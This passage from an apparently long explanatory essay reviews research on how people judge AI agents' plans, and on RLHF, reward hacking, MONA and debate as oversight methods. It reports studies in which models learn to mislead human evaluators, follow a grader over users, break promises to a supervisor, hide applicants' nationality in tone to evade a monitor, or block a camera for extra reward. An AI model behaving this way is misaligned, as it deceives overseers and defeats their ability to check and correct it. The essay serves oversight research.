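Developers in the interviews often took passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. This can be sound if the tests are good, as several of them said, but every silent defect in the Python study passed its tests. Other developers skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries for anything that looked odd. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

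The developers were most trusting when they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. Every step of the migration plan might look just as legitimate to an overseer who has never moved a database.

Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. But their agreement is weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

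Some of the developers' habits should make plans easier to judge. They broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and some went through several drafts with the agent, asking why it had chosen an approach. They checked more strictly when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. We can't tell from the interviews how often any of these habits led to a wrong decision, because the researchers did not check the developers' work.

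### Do ratings of proposals predict results?

Like an agent's plan, a research proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, and someone has to decide whether it should go ahead. Experts rate proposals all the time, but few of these ratings are compared with how the work turns out, because most rejected proposals are never carried out.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses expert opinion as its standard. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the "right" answer for each pair is the proposal that one researcher preferred.

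Other researchers chose the same proposal 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues treat as an estimate of expert accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposals, so this figure measures how often experts agree, not how often they pick the proposal that would work better. If a well-told but unworkable proposal impressed all of them, they would all count as accurate.

The 77% also applies only to pairs with an apparently clear winner. The researcher whose preference became the answer had to be strongly confident after discussion and had to score the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion, with no selection by confidence, researchers agreed on proposals for the same question only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards and reached 68% only for judgments in which the researcher was strongly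 confident. Unlike in the Python study, confidence was therefore somewhat informative, at least about whether other experts would agree.

AI judges, meaning AIs in the overseer's role, did worse. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. One cause was that the models favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A close fit between proposal and question is a kind of coherence, and the models seem to have mistaken it for quality.

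Experts don't always agree with themselves either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University, who did not know that an idea would be repeated, rate the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The consistency of their overall scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the scale from 0 to 10, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had really changed.

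Ratings of whether the idea could be implemented, the question closest to a plan's chance of success, were about as unstable. An overseer who approves a plan one day might have rejected it on another. This noise would also make the effect of a narrative harder to detect. If people's estimates vary a lot from one occasion to the next, an experiment needs many participants to show that a connected account raises them by 0.05 on average, and finding no difference with few participants would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

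Testing whether ratings predict results requires carrying out the plans. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea about language models to carry out, which either experts or an AI had proposed. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

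Reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas before anyone had tried them. After execution, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

This is the best evidence here that AI proposals can look better than they turn out to be. It also fits the earlier argument that experience with human plans can lead reviewers to trust AI plans too much.

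Several things could explain the larger fall. The AI's ideas may have been more appealingly written, or they may have had practical problems that showed up only when people tried them, such as an experiment that cost too much to run. Reviewers of a finished paper also judge its results, and an idea that sounded novel may seem less exciting if those results are poor. The study compared different ideas, so it can't separate the effect of how the AI presented its ideas from the effect of what it proposed.

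### The missing comparison

Each of these studies took some, but not all, of three steps: giving people the same plan with more or less narrative, asking them to estimate its chance of success, and then measuring how often it succeeded.

| Study | What people judged | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Plans for everyday tasks | Whether a barer version of the same plan would have earned less trust |
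| Chen and colleagues | Plans for robot puzzles | Whether an explanation that doesn't reveal the answer changes trust |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Records of finished web tasks | Whether a flowchart hides more errors than a specification of the same task |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | Whether the agent's account of its code affected people's confidence |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Their own agents' work | How often each shortcut leads to a wrong approval |
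| Baig and colleagues | Pairs of research proposals | Whether the preferred proposal would have worked better |
| Zhang and colleagues | One research idea, twice | Whether either rating predicts a result |
| Si, Hashimoto and Yang | Research ideas before and after execution | Whether presentation or content caused the AI's larger fall |

The study of everyday tasks comes closest to testing the hypothesis on plans, because it measured both trust and success for the same six plans. Adding a version of each plan without the causal links would have tested part of the hypothesis. But participants could only answer yes or no, which could have hidden an effect. If the causal links had raised someone's estimate from 0.60 to 0.75, that person might have answered yes to both versions.

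## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval?

An effect too small to detect in an experiment could still matter in training. If a connected account raises overseers' estimates by only 0.05 on average, it will change few individual decisions. But when approval is used as a training score, training over thousands of plans favours whatever raises that score.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the scores on people's judgments. Asking people about every output would be too expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the scores. If people rate a connected account of the database migration slightly above a plain list of the same steps, the reward model can learn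 that preference and pass it on to the agent without anyone intending it. A score is a single number, so training reinforces a high-scoring plan in the same way whether it scored well because it was sound or because it was persuasive.

### Choosing the best of 16 plans

Suppose an agent writes 16 plans for the migration, and training reinforces the one with the highest score. Each plan's score is its quality plus its persuasiveness, which here means anything that raises the score without improving the plan. Quality and persuasiveness are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

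If overseers could see quality directly, the plan they chose would have an average quality of 1.77, the expected value of the largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution. Because they see only the total score, the plan they choose has an average quality of 1.25. Its total score averages 2.50, and half of that is persuasiveness. To get an average quality of 1.77 using the total score, they would have to choose from about 100 plans.

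If q is the standard deviation of quality and p is that of persuasiveness, then

expected quality of the winner = 1.77 × q² / √(q² + p²).

The winner's score averages 1.77 times the scores' standard deviation of √(q² + p²). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that quality and error contribute to this score in proportion to their variances, so quality accounts for q² / (q² + p²) of it. In the table, q is always 1.

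| Standard deviation of persuasiveness | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The loss depends on how much the plans vary in persuasiveness, because selection works only on differences between plans. If a narrative style added 3 points to every plan, the same plan would still win, but a style that adds even a little to only some plans can change the winner.

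The harm from persuasiveness also depends on how much the plans vary in quality. A standard deviation of 0.5 for persuasiveness does little harm when quality varies twice as much. But if the agent's plans were nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.25, persuasiveness would account for four fifths of the winner's lead. A small bias in overseers may therefore do most of its harm late in training, once the agent has learned to avoid obvious mistakes and its plans differ mainly in how it presents them.

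Statisticians call the gap between the winner's score and its true quality the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this gap in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These errors came from luck with particular questions, so more questions reduced them. Asking more overseers would likewise reduce errors that vary from person to person, but it would not reduce errors from a shared liking for tidy narratives.

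In this simple model, choosing by score is always better than choosing at random, but real training can do worse. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for a high score from a small model, the score from the large one first rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce that fall.

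Two theoretical papers describe when errors in a measure make it harmful to select on that measure. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), selecting on an imperfect measure does little damage if its errors are normally distributed, but can do severe damage if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the spread of the errors depends on quality, picking the best-scoring of ever more candidates leads to the level of quality with the widest spread of errors, even if that level is worse than a random choice.

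For example, suppose the agent writes eight sound plans with a quality of 1 and eight poor plans with a quality of −1. The sound plans follow a procedure that overseers know well, so their persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 0.5. The poor plans rely on unfamiliar tools, and their persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 3. If overseers compared one plan of each kind, they would choose the sound one about three times in four, but if they compared all 16, they would choose a poor one about four times in five.

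### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

The best-known experiment on this question is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They trained one version with a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and another with a specialised reward model, based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They also trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests, which they used as a stand-in for human checks.

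They then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. The last column of the table covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
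|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The student evaluators weren't making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

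Before training for approval, a model's argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which gave the mistake away. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their causal errors were subtler, and their invented evidence was more believable. Training had removed incoherence that helps an overseer reject a bad plan. The problem lay in the reward, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

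This evidence is now much weaker than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training had cut the passages so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

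Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model with the full passages and prompted it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with its reward. This nearly reverses the original result, but they tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming result may be more reliable. The training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their work, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also do not dispute the general risk that models trained on human feedback will learn to mislead people.

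In a reply on the same page, Wen's team argues that many developers have to shorten texts, and that real raters often have no time to check a long passage. The second point is fair for plans, since an overseer who reads a migration plan without looking at the database is in much the same position as a reward model that never sees the passage. However, Chandna and colleagues also tried withholding the missing information again while keeping the newer model. Accuracy then stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so a grader that can't check the facts doesn't always produce the original result.

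Developers might not notice faulty feedback. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, which suggests that the models are fairly robust, but even then the standard measure of their accuracy hardly changed. A consistent preference for connected accounts could be even harder to spot, because raters who share it would agree with one another.

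### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn a more general lesson, that it helps to work out what its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs in training) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training.

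The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one programming style and the users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. A model that acts only to help its users should follow the users' style in both cases. The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the last version followed the grader's preference more than the first did. When the conflict was between users and leadership, the models' behaviour changed much less during training.

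In another test, which measured honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

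These results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The grader was also a machine, so the study doesn't show that a model will tailor a plan to a human overseer. If one did, the problem would be worse than in the example of the 16 plans, where the agent needs no information about who will read its work. An agent that detected its overseer's tastes could give a manager a smooth story and an engineer a page of test results, so differences between overseers would no longer cancel out.

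Using an AI judge as the grader may only replace one set of preferences with another. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared ordinary AI analyses of document collections with analyses from a procedure that prompted the model to state assumptions, look for gaps and challenge its own conclusions. AI judges from three model families all scored the structured analyses higher, by 8% to 32%. Of four human experts who did not know which analyses were which, two preferred the ordinary ones, one preferred the structured ones and one saw no real difference. The two who preferred the ordinary analyses thought the structured ones spelled out what everyone in the field already knew. Four experts are too few to show what experts generally prefer, but the AI judges' preference was consistent and also appeared with fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026),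 AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for people. Adding more AI judges may not help, since *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three of them agreed with one another far more than human annotators did, but their judgments followed a different pattern from the humans'.

### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

Developers could avoid rewarding persuasive plans by rewarding results, but an agent can learn to manipulate results too. In the migration, it might first write a check that only compares record counts, then make a careless copy that passes it. Neither action earns much reward alone, and an overseer may not notice how they work together. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) as a remedy.

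Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards from all later actions.

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

The optimization is "myopic", or short-sighted, because later results don't affect the reward for an action. All the foresight comes from the overseer. Under MONA, an agent that writes a weak comparison, such as a count of the records, is rewarded only if the overseer expects that comparison to be useful. The agent gains nothing if a bad copy later passes, so the overseer doesn't have to detect the trick or even think of it.

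Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs passed those tests but did badly on hidden ones. The model trained with MONA got lower scores in training, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

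In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a teacher's finances favourably when the teacher was Welsh and described the same finances doubtfully when the teacher was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

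The third was a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that a neural network did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. Those figures assume an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath used an overseer that had learned from examples, the agent still didn't cheat, but in the best run it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agent may have had too little practice.

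The overseer's judgment of plans matters more under MONA because bad results can no longer correct it. Suppose a smoothly written plan has a 0.60 chance of success but the overseer forecasts 0.75, while a plainer plan has a 0.65 chance and the overseer forecasts 0.65. Rewarding honestly measured results would favour the plainer plan in the long run, but MONA would keep favouring the smoothly written one however often it failed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well. They add that such manipulation can become more likely if the agent explains an action before the overseer rates it, and a causal narrative is one such explanation.

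Letting results back into the forecast can undo the benefit. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten applications. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. A company could still check its overseers' past forecasts against results to see whether those forecasts were too optimistic. But the more closely approval follows the results of the agent's own plans, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

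Training can wait for the overseer to make a careful forecast. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a prediction market or commission a research team. Better forecasters bring a different risk, since traders who spotted the hidden nationality might predict a high reward without reporting the trick. In the safest version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. They would then have to work out the remaining steps, which might expose a gap that a persuasive account had hidden. This version is also the most restrictive, because the agent can't learn any strategy that its overseer couldn't carry out.

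Even the looser versions of MONA rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for then-current systems. They also advised combining it with methods that help overseers judge a single action, such as debate between two AI systems.

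## Does a second AI arguing against the plan help the judge?

An overseer who reads only an agent's account of its own plan hears one side, and people seem to make too little allowance for arguments they haven't heard. Debate supplies the other side. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI. Each system is rewarded for winning, so the one arguing against a plan has an incentive to find the plan's weakest step. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

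### An argument about one step

Suppose a second AI argues against the plan to move the customer database. It objects to step 2, claiming that the new database will reject the old date format. The first agent answers that the supplier's documentation lists this format as supported. The second AI replies that the documentation describes version 9, while the company has installed version 8. The overseer can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without having to understand the rest of the plan. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar exchange about a code review to show how debate could let people supervise work too complex for them to check in full.

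If the critic is right and the overseer lowers the probability of step 2 from 0.90 to 0.30, the chance that every step works falls from 0.59 to 0.20. Attacking a single step is less useful when the risk is spread evenly, as in the original plan, where no step has a probability below 0.85. A critic looking for one bad step might find nothing serious, and the overseer might conclude that the plan is safe. The critic would have to argue that six modest risks add up, which gives the overseer no single fact to check.

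### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same kind of position as the judge in a consultancy.

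*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked people to answer questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read. The debaters had the story and could quote short passages from it. Most debaters were members of a university debating team, but GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and only AI debaters.

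Two later studies used real-world topics instead of fiction. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about. All the judges in the table are human.

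| Study | Who argued | Extra material for those arguing | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 49% | 58% |

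Judges' accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with a single adviser, except in GPT-4's debates in 2023. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued alone for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Skilled human advisers deceived their judges 40% of the time. About half of judges' mistakes with human advisers involved failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An overseer has the same problem if an agent's plan omits the version number.

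Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive arguments. They had AI models write several versions of an argument and kept the one most likely to win over a judge, much like the selection among 16 plans described earlier. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than its opponent did. If this holds for plans, more persuasive arguments could help the judge when a second AI argues against the plan.

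The earlier result may not hold, however. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, and suggests that this advantage could shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. Its experiments used conversations with an AI persuader, not debates, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result.

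In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% with debate. For people with sceptical views, debate's advantage was smaller and not significant. An overseer who rightly doubts a plan needs similar protection against being persuaded to approve it.

The result from Carro and colleagues is less certain than the table suggests. The debate group improved significantly, from 41% to 58% after the debate, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some people may have improved just by dropping their first answer. The group with a single adviser started at 51%. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups of that size could easily be due to chance.

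None of these studies asked anyone to judge a plan, and every question had a known answer. The results may also depend a lot on the story being hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared methods on nine tasks, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But judges did clearly better with debate than without help only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On questions of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the results were mixed. Debate may therefore help an overseer more with facts in company files they haven't read than with predicting whether the copying will finish by Saturday night.

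### The better story can still win

With two AIs arguing, the overseer may have to choose between two coherent stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters worked from the same facts, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

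The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. An advantage for speaking first would be worrying for plan approval, where the agent proposing the plan naturally goes first. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

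Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been better detectives to begin with, but the difference fits the migration example, where the critic helps most by pointing the overseer to something they can look up.

### Beating an adviser who is usually right

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate can easily outperform a single adviser who is wrong half the time. They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, and AI judges were then equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges accepted far fewer wrong choices and slightly fewer right ones, so debate helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

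Overall accuracy can hide such an improvement. Suppose that 90 of an agent's 100 plans are sound. An overseer who approves them all is right 90% of the time but approves ten faulty plans. An overseer who listens to debates and is right about 80% of the sound plans and 80% of the faulty ones has lower accuracy but approves only two faulty plans. This overseer also rejects 18 sound plans, which may or may not be an acceptable trade.

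A method can also look better than it is if people simply agree with the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. It seemed that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggests that part of the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

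For example, suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a test with four choices per question and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. The model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person defers to it whenever they don't know the answer, their score is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85.

This scores higher than either the person or the model alone, although the person has not assessed any of the model's reasoning. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score is just the model's 75%.

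The evidence for this explanation comes from questions testing factual knowledge. People sent fewer messages in conversations that led to right answers (4.5 on average) than in those that led to wrong ones (5.6), and they did best when they sent none. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people could rarely have known the answer beforehand.

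Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with a model that was right 75% of the time by itself. Those who only chatted with the model scored 69%, and those who also read a short AI-written argument for each answer scored 73%. Neither group did better than the model alone.

These arguments were one-turn debates, without a longer exchange of rebuttals. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, mentions earlier research on training models to debate, where a similar setup was the strongest alternative to debate. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from hearing both cases, and less from the exchange between the debaters.

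In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The half who also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

On average, the research raised people's confidence in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". An overseer could likewise read ten pages of documentation consistent with the migration plan and miss the one that contradicts it.

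A critic that pointed to that page might have helped. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds, and they caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried. However, they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading AI model that chose its own answer.

### Training with a critic

Debate can also supply the score used in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). A weaker AI judge read each solution and its critique and decided whether the answer was right. This setup is closer to plan review than the earlier debates, because the critic attacks one proposal and doesn't have to defend a rival one.

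Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy remained near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a company training an agent to plan would seldom have an answer key to help it decide when to stop training.

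The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for subtle objections. If a company trained a critic without such a limit, the critic might talk overseers out of sound plans.

Training on this scale usually requires AI judges, and debate doesn't always help them. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

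### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic can lose even when it knows that an argument is wrong. Suppose an AI claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. A quick test shows both sides that the number is not prime, but not what its factors are. The AI divides the numbers up to that number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but neither side has an efficient way to find out which. If the critic challenges one range, the AI divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. After three rounds, a critic that chooses at random will have found the flaw in only one debate in 1,000.

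An agent could split a migration into 200 small steps that all look reasonable. The critic might have good evidence that about half of such migrations fail and still be unable to name the step that will go wrong. Under ordinary debate rules, the critic would probably lose. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a debater may cause it without planning to deceive.

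### Estimating the parts

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, lets the second AI express doubt without naming the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and for how they combine. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. In this last round, the prover's reward is

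direction × (outcome − estimate),

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the prover earns similar rewards for spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 0.9 chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a claim at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Yet the estimator has given the overall claim, that the number is prime, a probability of zero. An estimator that gives every claim a low probability does badly, because the prover can pick a claim it knows to be true. If the estimator gave that claim 0.4, the prover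 would gain 0.6.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows whether each claim it makes is true and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one that hides the flaw in its argument, without much more computing power than the prover has. If these conditions almost always hold, and training leads the prover to its best strategy against an estimator that responds well, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

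Stability means that small errors in the parts can't greatly change the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

and the argument is more stable when ρ is smaller. The first version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

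Many plans fit this condition poorly. If a migration needs all six steps to work, ρ is 6, the highest value possible for six parts. With a 5% chance of error in each step, the plan could fail up to 30% of the time. ρ is only 2 for a six-section research report that is useful if any four sections are good. The report fails only if at least three sections fail, which can happen at most 10% of the time with the same 5% chance of error in each section.

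The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. For d = 2, that is 1/8 for the report but only 1/216 for the migration, so honest answers are much harder to pick out in training. A prover that can't find a stable argument may lose even if its plan is sound. The method therefore errs towards rejecting plans. This is safer than approving bad ones, but it could make the method of little use for long plans in which every step must succeed.

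The guarantee also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, which they can't reliably do for forecasts such as when the copying will finish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave open how to adapt the method to training language models. No debater in the experiments described above, on human judges and on training, had the task of assigning probabilities to the parts of an argument.

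## Does asking for a probability at each step improve the judgment?

Like the estimator in prover-estimator debate, an overseer can give each step of a plan a probability and then multiply the probabilities. The result is the joint probability, which a causal narrative normally leaves out. But the method replaces one hard estimate with several smaller ones, each of which can also be wrong.

### The procedure

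The overseer starts by writing down an overall estimate, before doing any arithmetic. Suppose it is 0.80 for the weekend migration.

The overseer then decides what would count as success at each step. "By six o'clock on Sunday, every customer's name, address and balance matches the old database" will be either true or false, while "Repair mismatches" is too vague to assign a probability to. Together the definitions should cover everything the goal requires, and no failure should count against two steps. If a record garbled in copying counts as a failure of both step 3 and step 4, the final figure will be too low.

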